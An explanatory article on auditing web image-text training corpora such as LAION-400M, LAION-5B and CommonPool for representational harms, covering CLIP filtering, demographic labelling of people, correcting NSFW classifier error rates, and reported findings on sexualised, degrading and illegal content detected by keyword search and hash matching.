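# Auditing image-text training data for representational harms before training

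## How web image-text corpora are made and what harms an audit looks for

An image-text corpus is a collection of pictures paired with text, on which developers train AI models. The largest contain billions of pairs from the public web. Developers used such corpora to train OpenAI's CLIP, which measures how well a text fits a picture, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts. An audit is a systematic search of a corpus for material that may do harm once a model has learned from it, such as pornography, records of abuse, slurs, and skewed or degrading portrayals of social groups. Since 2021 researchers have audited several web corpora and found all of these. Developers have responded by filtering pairs, rewriting captions, removing explicit images and balancing the groups that appear. A cleaner corpus does not guarantee a better model, because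 a change to the data can lower bias on one measure, group or task and raise it on another, an effect called displacement.

### From a web page to a list of links

The image tag in a web page's code gives the address of the picture file and may also carry a short text, called alt-text. Screen readers read this text aloud to people who cannot see the picture, and search engines use it to index the page. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's illustrated investigation of one large corpus, shows alt-text working as intended with a photograph from a garden shop's website labeled "Garden center worker selling potted flower". It puts the share of web images with any alt-text at under 40%, and much of what exists is advertising copy or keywords for search engines.

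The makers of a corpus usually start from Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. A snapshot from around 2022 held about 3 billion pages. A program searches the snapshot's metadata files and extracts every image tag that has alt-text. Each image becomes one row in a table, with its web address and alt-text.

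*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how such rows were then processed for the largest public corpus of its day. A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages, and texts with no detectable language, which were often names of products or places. About 300 small rented machines then downloaded the images. A first cleaning discarded texts of fewer than five characters, image files under five kilobytes, redundant images and files that looked malicious.

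None of these steps checks whether the text has anything to do with the picture. For that, the makers used CLIP filtering. An existing CLIP model turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and the text $y$ into another list of the same length, $h(y)$. The score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{g(x)\cdot h(y)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(y)\rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean the two lists point the same way, and a score near 0 that they are unrelated. In practice, even good captions score low. Buschek and Thorp counted only 22,645 images above 0.5 in all of LAION-5B, and the highest scores went mostly to pictures containing printed words that the alt-text repeats. So the score is a rough guide to whether a text describes a picture, and some things that raise it have little to do with description.

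The makers then choose a threshold and discard every pair that scores below it. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) set it at 0.3 for the earlier *LAION-400M* after looking at examples. For LAION-5B the threshold was 0.28 for English texts (the part called LAION-2B-en) and 0.26 for the rest, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. In *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) instead kept the top-scoring 30% of the 12.8 billion pairs in their pool, CommonPool, or about 3.8 billion. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of this filter, reports that the cut fell at 0.243 with one version of CLIP and at 0.281 with another. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the scores.

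Gadre and colleagues chose to keep 30% of pairs because, among the shares they tried, it gave the most accurate models on standard tests of image recognition and retrieval. They did not consider how the remaining pairs portray people when making this choice. Buschek and Thorp found that raising LAION-5B's threshold by just 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, the first audit of LAION-400M, showed that the score can favour the worse of two captions. They gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The one describing an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, and the one calling her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION-400M's filter would have kept only the second. Birhane and colleagues chose the example by hand and call it a corner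 case, so it shows that the filter can fail this way, but not how often. Hong and colleagues later measured at scale which groups the filter excludes.

The makers publish the corpus as a list of links. Each row gives a picture's address, text, dimensions, CLIP score and a flag from an NSFW filter, a classifier for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content. Anyone who trains on the corpus has to download the pictures again. This is quick; for LAION-400M, Schuhmann and colleagues downloaded 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine. But pages disappear, and by September 2022 Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, could recover 375.7 million pairs, 90.7% of the original list. Two groups that download the same corpus a year apart therefore train on slightly different pictures, and an audit, strictly speaking, describes only the copy that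 the auditors downloaded.

### The corpora that auditors study

A handful of corpora recur in this literature.

| Corpus | Maker | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | LAION, a German nonprofit | 413 million pairs | LAION published the links in 2021 |
| LAION-5B | LAION | 5.85 billion pairs | LAION published the links in 2022 and took them offline in December 2023 |
| LAION-2B-en | LAION (the English part of LAION-5B) | 2.32 billion pairs | Same as LAION-5B |
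| CommonPool | Researchers at the University of Washington, Columbia, Apple, LAION and elsewhere | 12.8 billion pairs | Public list of links |
| WebLI | Google | 10 billion images, 12 billion alt-texts | Google has not released it |
| WebImageText | OpenAI | 400 million pairs | OpenAI has not released it |

OpenAI trained the original CLIP, presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), on a corpus called WebImageText. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built the corpus by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query. That cap balanced the subjects to some degree. LAION set out to provide an open substitute, but its pipeline has no such step, so how often a subject appears in the corpus depends on how many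 of its pairs pass the filter.

CommonPool is the closest of these to raw web data. Gadre and colleagues began with about 88 billion candidate pairs from Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and 2022, tried to download 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. They discarded around 19% because the image or the text was flagged as unsafe, removed near-copies of the pictures in standard test sets, and drew 12.8 billion at random from the 13.1 billion that remained. They also blurred the faces that a detector found. CLIP filtering comes afterwards and is up to the user, so auditors can compare the pairs before and after the filter. DataComp-1B, the training set the same researchers recommend, keeps 1.4 billion pairs that pass the 30% cut and whose pictures also resemble those in ImageNet, an older collection of labelled images.

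*PaLI* (2022) introduced WebLI, a Google corpus with texts in 109 languages. Google trained its PaLI model on the highest-scoring 10% of the pairs. Outsiders cannot examine WebLI or WebImageText. Most published audits cover LAION's corpora and CommonPool because auditors can access them. These audits don't show that the closed corpora are any cleaner.

OpenAI's private data still influences the open corpora, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on that data, to select the pairs in LAION-400M and LAION-5B. Researchers then trained new CLIP models on these datasets. Birhane and colleagues call this "data-incest". They also point out that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP put any deployed use of the model out of scope. LAION likewise advised against using LAION-5B outside academic research, but the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two image generators with millions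 of users, trained on it.

### How models learn from the pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts. In each training step the two networks process a batch of $N$ pairs, and the training program compares every image with every text. It then adjusts both networks so that each image scores higher with its own text than with the other $N-1$ texts in the batch, and each text higher with its own image. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with text $j$, and $\tau$ for a scaling factor that is also learned, the quantity to minimise is

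$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term trains the model to pick the text that belongs to a given image, and the second trains it to pick the image that belongs to a given text. No person labels what a picture contains. The model's only evidence that a picture shows a doctor, a criminal or a beautiful woman is that those words appeared in the alt-text of that picture or similar ones. After training, a user can classify a new picture by writing candidate labels and taking the one with the highest score, or search a collection by typing a query. In both cases, the results reproduce the associations in the corpus.

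Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion use the same pairs to learn how to remove noise from pictures. During training, random noise is added to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its text. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. If most training pictures with "CEO" in their text show men, removing noise with that word in the prompt will most likely produce a man. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-2B-en and two other subsets of LAION-5B, one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that a model rated as attractive. Its first versions also used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts, so an audit of LAION covers only part of what shaped them.

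A very large corpus can plausibly make up for random errors in its image-text pairs, but not for errors that consistently favor one association. Google researchers trained a model called ALIGN on more than a billion lightly filtered pairs and argued that the corpus was large enough for correct captions to outweigh wrong ones. The model's accuracy supported their argument. But if web pages attach sexual words to pictures of Latina women far more often than to pictures of other people, a larger sample from the same web only gives the model a more precise estimate of that association.

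### Representational harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm from biased software, allocative and representational. Crawford presented the distinction in a keynote that year at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Gizmodo quoted her as saying that an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". This is the classic worry about biased software, for instance that a bank's system will keep refusing mortgages to women. Crawford defined a representational harm as one that occurs when a system helps keep a group subordinate because of its identity, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan. Her examples included Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

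Representational and allocative harms can be connected. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement while looking up an applicant may reject them because of it. Crawford argued that the association does harm even if no employer sees it, because it affects how people understand a group. Image models are used more to depict and describe people than to distribute resources, so representational harm is the main concern for their training data.

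*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides these harms into types. It studies software that tags pictures, and because a tagged picture is much like an image-text pair, most of its examples apply directly. Pairing a photograph of a female doctor with the text "nurse" is stereotyping, which means applying an over-generalised belief that helps keep a group in a subordinate position. Pairing a picture of a religious community's wedding clothes with "costume" is demeaning, because it treats the group's traditions as less worthy of respect. Pairing a picture of women suffragists on a march with "people walking street" is erasing, because the text is accurate but omits the women and their cause. The fourth type, reifying, means treating a social group as a natural category that anyone can identify from appearance. Auditors risk doing this themselves,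 because counting groups in a corpus requires labels for perceived gender or race. A person or classifier assigns these labels from appearance, and they do not record how anyone identifies.

This scheme has no separate type for sexualising, which could be filed under demeaning. Audits of web corpora treat it separately because it is so common. Birhane and colleagues found a class of harmless pictures in LAION-400M, such as a plain portrait of a woman, whose texts contained pornographic keywords next to an ordinary description. Conversely, some pornographic pictures have texts that contain only a word for a nationality or a family relation.

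Definitions of representational harm are still changing. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier definitions were too loose to measure against, and propose stricter ones for systems that generate language. In their account, stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treats the trait in question as a mark of real membership. A stereotype can be flattering. Erasing makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, but *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) notes that this defines the act of erasing and leaves readers to infer what erasure itself is. Corvi and colleagues also insist on separating what a system does from its effect on people, and a training corpus is a further step removed from that effect. A degrading pair in LAION-5B may never influence an output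 that anyone sees, so audit counts measure exposure to a risk.

Katzman and colleagues sort existing methods for measuring these types of harm into five families, only two of which can be applied to a corpus without a trained model. The first identifies items that are objectionable in themselves, such as a slur or an explicit image. The second compares distributions to measure representation bias or association bias. Representation bias is a gap between how often a group appears and a chosen target share. Association bias is a difference between groups in how often they appear with a concept, such as an occupation or crime. The other three families test a trained model's accuracy across groups, alter its input to see whether the output changes, or inspect its internal representations.

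Reducing one harm can also increase another. Katzman and colleagues give the example of Tumblr, a blogging platform whose ban on adult content also removed posts from queer communities. The filter was meant to stop demeaning material, but it erased a group. The same can happen when a developer deletes suspect pairs from a corpus.

### Why audit before training

Audits of image-text data grew out of audits of labelled image collections. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew it after critics documented slurs among its labels. In 2019, when ImageNet was ten years old, its curators recommended removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories for people. Birhane and colleagues found developers still training on the unfiltered version in 2021.

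Correcting the data after training takes a lot of compute as well as time. One training run at DataComp's largest scale took 81 hours on 512 GPUs, about 40,000 GPU-hours, for a single CLIP model. A developer who later finds a problem and removes it from the data has to repeat the run. The alternative is to remove what the model learned from the problematic data while keeping the rest, which Birhane and colleagues describe as tenuous and laborious. Large networks can memorise individual training examples, even ones that occur once, so a model may retain an illegal image in some form after its link is removed from the dataset.

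Collecting image-text data costs very little. In 2021, LAION estimated that 5,000 dollars would add at least a billion pairs. But a person who looked at each picture in LAION-5B for one second, eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years to check them all.

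## How auditors sample and label hundreds of millions of images

Auditors cannot look at every picture, so they draw a sample or run software over the whole corpus. They find the people in the pictures and label what the pictures or texts contain. Then they compare some of the labels with human judgement and, ideally, correct the totals for the errors they find. Any of these steps can distort the result.

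### Drawing a sample

Storage and computing costs limit how much an auditor can examine. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, put the storage needed for LAION-2B-en at 6.2 terabytes and could not afford commercial image analysis on that scale. They audited only alt-texts, sampling 100,000 rows from each of LAION-400M's 32 files and LAION-2B-en's 128 files. This gave them 3.2 million texts from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, which a program then scored for hateful language.

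When a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ items has some property, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The program flagged 0.298% of the 3.2 million LAION-400M texts in the sample, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.292% to 0.304%. For a single file of 100,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.017 percentage points, so chance should spread the files between roughly 0.26% and 0.33%. The 32 files fell within that range. LAION therefore seems to have shuffled the rows before splitting them into files, and an auditor with little storage can treat one file as a fair sample of the corpus.

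A narrow interval applies only to the corpus that was sampled. Birhane and colleagues projected the upper end of their LAION-400M interval onto LAION-2B-en and predicted at most 7.1 million flagged pairs. When they sampled LAION-2B-en, they estimated at least 7.9 million. LAION's lower CLIP threshold for the second corpus may explain part of the gap, and the new pages may also have had a higher share of harmful content.

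Hong and colleagues sampled 100,000 images from CommonPool, of which about 18,000 contained faces and about 11,000 contained exactly one. Dividing those by gender, age and race leaves few pictures of the less common groups, so counting them requires a much larger sample or a full scan.

### Labelling every person in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues ran the object detector YOLO11 over every image in their copy of LAION-400M, and it drew a box around each person it found. They kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.25, a low threshold that misses fewer people but lets in more false detections. This gave 276.8 million boxes (an appendix to the paper gives 267.4 million). One annotator then checked 200 images. In 82.5% all the boxes were right, in 10% a box surrounded something that was not a person, and in 7.5% at least one person had no box.

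A detector that misses some groups more than others would skew every later count. To test for this, Girrbach and colleagues used Phase and FACET, two image collections in which human annotators had marked people and labeled their apparent gender and ethnicity or skin tone. The detector did slightly better on men and White people in Phase, and on women and people with darker skin in FACET. Because these differences were small and in opposite directions, the detector is unlikely to explain a large gap between groups.

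The pictures in this copy measure 256 by 256 pixels, and a person in the background may take up only a few pixels. To find the smallest usable box, the researchers cropped 1,286 people from Phase, shrank the crops step by step, and used InternVL3, a model that answers questions about pictures in text, to label each person's gender. Its answers matched the human labels 90% of the time once the shorter side reached 30 pixels. The researchers dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which removed 28% of the boxes and left 199.9 million in 107.5 million images. People in crowds and backgrounds are therefore largely missing from the counts. The researchers tested the limit only for gender, though they note that race has fewer distinct visual cues.

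Girrbach and colleagues used three large vision-language models to label a few million boxes, then trained a small, fast classifier on the results, because running the large models on all 200 million boxes would have taken too much computation. For gender, they drew 3 million boxes and had InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6 label each one "male", "female", "mixed" (people of both genders in one box) or "unclear". They shuffled the order of the options because some models tend to pick a particular letter. They accepted a label only where all three models gave the same one, and took 25,000 boxes per category. LLaVA-1.6 almost never chose "mixed", so for that category they replaced it with Qwen2.5-VL and filled about a quarter of the places with boxes on which only two of the three models agreed.

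The classifier trained on these labels reached 97.2% accuracy on 10,000 held-out boxes. But these came from the same selection as the training boxes, and the three models had not agreed on more than a quarter of the 3 million. The 97.2% therefore measures how well the classifier reproduces the models' shared answer on fairly clear pictures. On pictures labelled by people, accuracy was 95% for Phase and 90% for FACET. The researchers attributed the lower figure to errors in FACET's labels, since several other models disagreed with those labels at a similar rate.

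Labeling race took an extra step. The categories were Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each one, the researchers searched the alt-texts for country names and related words, such as "Nigeria" or "Chicana", and drew a million boxes from the matching images. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it the category being searched for, which left 33.5% of the boxes for the Black category and 2.7% for the Latino category. They then trained a second classifier on 25,000 boxes per category, plus a set that all three models had labeled "unclear". This classifier reached 87.4%.

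That selection makes the scores for individual groups hard to interpret. The classifier did better on Latino people than on East or Southeast Asian people, probably in part because the few Latino boxes that passed were those that looked most stereotypically Latino. The test set also contained equal numbers of each group, whereas White people are about four times as common in LAION-400M as the next largest group. If the classifier labels even a small share of White people as Latino, those errors could make up a noticeable part of the Latino count.

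Requiring agreement suits an auditor who wants clean examples to learn from, but removing dangerous images calls for a different rule. *MONET* (2026), an open corpus for training text-to-image models, used several NSFW detectors and deleted any image that at least one of them flagged. This removed 1.19 million images, some of them harmless, but let fewer explicit ones through. A manual check of the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of known explicit images then found no more. Such a search is good at finding remaining images of a known kind, but it can't estimate how many remain because the 100 images are not a random sample.

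### How far people agree with the labels

Two people labelled 648 of the boxes by hand, chosen so that each predicted gender and race was represented. Girrbach and colleagues report the agreement on race as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of items with matching labels, and $p_e$ the share that would match if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random, then

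$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be far lower than the percentage of items on which labellers agree. For *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), a study of text-to-image models, two researchers labelled 2,250 generated images as safe or unsafe and agreed on 88.5% of them. Kappa was only 0.633 because most of the images were safe, so chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement.

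For race in LAION-400M, kappa averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier and 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier agrees with a human annotator nearly as well as another human does. The low agreement between people is the more important result. They disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian, and the classifier's disagreements with them followed a similar pattern. A better classifier would not settle these cases, because they have no agreed answer. True agreement is probably even lower, because the researchers used the classifier's predictions to choose the 648 boxes, which they say raised the figure.

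This pipeline's count by race therefore measures how people look to a typical annotator, and the boundaries between similar groups are blurry. Disagreement between annotators cannot explain the fourfold gap between White people and the next largest group, but a small difference between, say, Latino and Middle Eastern totals could change with a different pair of annotators. The classifier also labels White people "unclear" more often than others, so the corpus probably contains even more White people than the count shows. Its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tend to rise together, which may mean that it undercounts Black people too.

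Gender was much easier to label. Neither annotator chose "male" where the classifier had chosen "female", or the reverse. They disagreed with the classifier over the "unclear" and "mixed" categories, partly because it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

Finally, Girrbach and colleagues had a larger version of InternVL3 describe each person, marked in the picture by a red frame, and told it to give only objective details. Between 0.1% and 0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime-related word, and such words were nearly three times as common for men as for women. Some of these words may be harmless, for instance because they appear as lettering in the picture. Still, an auditor who looks for stereotypes in the descriptions may find some that the captioning model added.

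### Cheaper instruments

Searching the texts for words that name a group takes very little computation, and Hong and colleagues did this for all 12.8 million pairs in the small version of CommonPool. They had to discard the results for "white" and "black" because the words mostly described clothes. Keyword search also misses everyone whose group the text does not mention, as in the caption "Garden center worker selling potted flower", which gives no gender or race.

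Hong and colleagues used Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that finds faces in a picture and estimates each person's gender and age. It labels every face it finds male or female, and it can't label anyone whose face it doesn't find. Earlier research had shown that commercial gender classifiers make more errors for some groups than for others. Hong and colleagues left out pictures with several faces because the people in them might belong to different groups, so their results don't cover pictures of families, teams or crowds.

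To check Rekognition, the researchers built a third labeling method from the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people who stated their own gender and race. They used CLIP to find the portraits most similar to each CommonPool face, then assigned the face the most common gender among the seven nearest portraits and the most common race among the five nearest. On 160 held-out portraits, the method labeled gender correctly every time and race 90.6% of the time, but its accuracy on race was only 65% for Latino women. For 5,514 web images whose nearest portraits all had the same gender, the method's gender label matched Rekognition's 95.4% of the time. The researchers reviewed the 254 mismatches and found the portrait-based label correct more often than Rekognition's.

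This method needs a face detector but no trained demographic classifier. CommonPool's own face boxes were unsuitable because they often contained no human face. Accuracy on more portraits from the same database is also weak evidence of accuracy on web pictures. Hong and colleagues claim only that the labels record how CLIP groups faces, which is what matters for finding out how a CLIP filter treats those faces.

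### Objections to reading gender and race from appearance

All the image-based methods assign people to groups without asking them, and many researchers object to this in principle. A wrong gender label misgenders a real person. Using only two gender categories excludes non-binary people, which adds to their erasure. The usual race categories are also inconsistent: "Black" refers to skin colour, "Southeast Asian" to geography and "Hispanic" to ethnicity. Once researchers publish such labels for 200 million boxes, others may treat them as facts or use the classifiers for surveillance.

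Girrbach and colleagues accept most of this, but say they measure perception on purpose. They argue that image models learn stereotypes from how people look, and that these stereotypes affect people regardless of how they identify, so perceived labels are the right ones for tracing where a stereotype came from. Their only reason for leaving out a non-binary category is practical. An earlier version of InternVL rarely used that label, and human annotators used it for less than 1% of the people in FACET. They concede that leaving it out contributes to erasure. To limit misuse, they report only group statistics and release the demographic labels and classifiers only on request, to people who accept their terms.

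Hong and colleagues argue that auditing CommonPool by group requires imperfect labels, because the dataset comes with no information about who is in the pictures. If a filter keeps pictures labelled male more often than pictures labelled female, that difference is a fact about the filter even when some labels are wrong.

These replies justify using the labels to study associations and filters, but not to make claims about the people themselves, such as "7% of the people in this corpus are Black". Better labels would also not remove a problem of circularity. Girrbach and colleagues found their training examples for race by searching for country names, so the classifier may have learned to recognise national dress or a typical setting as well as faces. If so, a later finding that South Asian people appear with South Asian culture would partly reflect how the researchers built the classifier,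 as they acknowledge. This problem affects associations with crime or poverty less, because the searches didn't use those words.

### From flagged images to true numbers

Even an accurate classifier gives a misleading count of something rare. One example is LAION's NSFW classifier, which NVIDIA still includes in a toolkit for preparing training data. Birhane and colleagues cite LAION's report that the classifier was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled test images.

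Suppose a classifier correctly labels 96.1% of both explicit and harmless images, and 3% of a corpus is explicit. In a million images, it flags 28,830 of the 30,000 explicit ones and 37,830 of the 970,000 harmless ones, so only 43% of the flagged images are explicit. A developer who deletes everything flagged loses more harmless images than explicit ones. An auditor who reports the flagged share, 6.7%, as the explicit share gives a figure more than twice the true one.

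Auditors can undo this if they know two error rates separately. The sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of explicit images that the classifier flags, and the specificity, $Sp$, is the share of harmless images that it leaves alone. If $p$ is the true share of explicit images, the flagged share $q$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

$$q=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives an estimate that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

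$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

With $q=0.0667$ and both rates at 0.961, this returns the 3% of the example.

Figures for LAION-5B show why one accuracy score is not enough. Schuhmann and colleagues report that their classifier flagged 3% of the images. If it were 96.1% accurate on both explicit and harmless images, the formula would put the true share of explicit images at about minus 1%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the result is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-alarm rate. So the classifier cannot be equally accurate on both classes. On LAION-5B it must wrongly flag at most about 3% of harmless images, and the accuracy score does not measure how many explicit images it misses. If only 3% of the test images were explicit, a program that never flagged anything would have scored 97%. The same problem arises in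 *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, where the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion scored 80.2% on 1,992 images. Of these, 1,697 were safe, so answering "safe" every time would have scored 85%.

LAION reported that an earlier classifier caught 96.45% of explicit images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of harmless ones. If 3% of a corpus were explicit, only about 27% of the images it flagged would be explicit.

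The corrected figure also needs a wider margin of error, because auditors estimate the two rates from small test sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows a practical way to calculate that margin, though for a different classification task. The researchers measured sensitivity on 70 hand-labelled cases and specificity on 94. They then repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the data and both rates each time, and took their interval from the spread of the results. If a test set of 3,000 images contained only 90 explicit ones, a measured sensitivity of 96% would be uncertain by about four points either way.

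The correction stops working for very rare material. At one explicit image in a thousand and a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, about 98% of flags are wrong, and a tiny error in the assumed specificity throws the estimate far off. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, dealt with this problem by first narrowing the reports to a subset in which 78% of cases were genuine and applying the correction only there. An image auditor could do the same with pictures from known pornographic websites, though the result would not cover explicit pictures elsewhere. For known images of child sexual abuse, auditors rely mainly on hash matching, which compares files with a list of confirmed images.

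Most audits compare groups, and the effect of labeling errors on that comparison depends on whether the error rates are the same for each group. If sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$) are the same for both groups, false alarms cancel out and the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by $Se+Sp-1$. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives this formula. With both rates at 0.961, the measured gap is about 8% smaller than the true gap.

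NSFW classifiers, however, make more errors on some groups than on others. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of ordinary daily activities. They also wrongly flagged people with lighter skin and younger people more often. Such errors can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that 3% of pictures of women and 3% of pictures of men are explicit, and the classifier catches 96.1% of both, but wrongly flags 4% of the harmless pictures of women and 2% of those of men. It then flags 6.8% of the women's pictures and 4.8% of the men's. An auditor who treated every flag as correct would report that the corpus sexualises women 40% more often than men.

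Error rates also change with the pictures. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), Stable Diffusion's filter had an F1 score of 0.833 on sexual images from LAION-5B and 0.727 on AI-generated ones. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe images caught. Different checkers can also disagree widely on the same pictures. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three checkers on 400 generated images, which matched human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. An auditor therefore can't rely on the error rates in a classifier's documentation. The safest course is to hand-label a random sample from the corpus, large enough to estimate the rates for each group.

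A hand-labelled sample also helps when auditors relate the automatic labels to something else, such as the words in a caption. Simulations in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) showed that errors in automatic labels bias a regression, even when the errors are random. Modelling the errors using some hand-labelled cases removed the bias. This remedy is limited for perceived race because it treats the hand labels as the truth, and two annotators whose agreement (kappa) is 0.654 would supply different corrections.

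## Sexual, violent and illegal images: how they are detected and what was found

In their 2021 audit of LAION-400M, Birhane and colleagues used almost none of these instruments. They typed words into a search page, looked at the pictures that came back and described them. Later auditors relied less on looking at pictures and more on comparing files with lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This gave firmer numbers for CSAM, but counts of legal pornography and violent images are still rough.

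### Searching LAION-400M by hand

LAION released the corpus with a public search page, which used CLIP to find the pictures closest to a typed query. Using the version of 12 September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched for words that have nothing to do with sex: "big" and "small", "Indian" and "Nigerian", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) and "Latina". All of these returned pictures that clearly came from pornographic websites. Some results showed rape, and others were doctored photographs of famous women.

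This evidence is qualitative. The researchers chose the search words themselves, judged the results by eye and printed blurred samples, but did not report what share of the results for any word was explicit. Their searches show that such pictures were in the corpus and that someone looking for grandmothers would have seen them. We still don't know what share of the corpus's pictures of Latina women is pornographic, because the search page displayed only the closest few of 413 million pictures. CLIP may also have learned to associate "Latina" with pornography, in which case it would rank explicit pictures first even if they were uncommon.

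Because of this problem, Birhane and colleagues examined the texts. They took every row whose text contained "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "nun" or "latina", then checked whether the text or the web address contained any of seven strings, including "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult".

| Search word | Matching rows | Rows with one of the seven strings | Of those, rows that LAION had flagged as NSFW |
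|---|---|---|---|
| desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 |
| nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 |
| latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole corpus was NSFW. The percentages in the table are probably far too high, because a check this simple may find "hot" inside "photo", which is common in image URLs, and "adult" in a shop's listing for a nun costume. The researchers did not run the same check on neutral words, so there is no baseline to subtract. The last column is more informative, because even if only a tenth of the 11,782 "desi" rows were really explicit, LAION's flag would have missed most of them.

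Google decided in 2022 not to publicly release Imagen, a text-to-image model it had trained on LAION data. An audit of the data had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*.

Birhane and colleagues searched the corpus and also tested the CLIP score used to select its pairs. They tried the "housewife" caption for the astronaut Eileen Collins and two captions for Barack Obama's official portrait. The caption that called him a former president scored below LAION-400M's threshold, while the one that called him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it. This is probably because CLIP scores a caption by the associations in its own training data, including degrading ones. Birhane and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests, in which CLIP put about 14% of pictures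 of Black people into degrading categories.

The two examples are weaker evidence than they look. The "housewife" caption also mentions a smile and an orange jumpsuit, both visible in the photograph, and the "astronaut" caption does not. Those accurate details may account for some or all of the "housewife" caption's higher score, so a fair test would change one word at a time.

The researchers report that looking at this material gave them nausea and headaches. They worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the screens. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in most countries, so auditors need a way to detect them without looking at them.

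### Matching fingerprints

A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that can be used to identify it. Child-protection organisations examine abuse images, compute a hash for each one and share the list. An auditor computes hashes for the files in a corpus and compares them with the list, without opening a picture. The largest American list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

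Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, identify exact copies. If anyone resizes the picture or changes a single pixel, the hash comes out completely different. False matches are therefore extremely rare, but an altered copy escapes. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, summarise what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The program reports a match when the distance between the hash of a picture $x$ and the hash of a listed image $y$ is no more than a chosen threshold $t$:

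$$d\big(h(x),h(y)\big)\le t$$

With a low $t$, the auditor misses heavily altered copies. With a high $t$, harmless pictures start to match.

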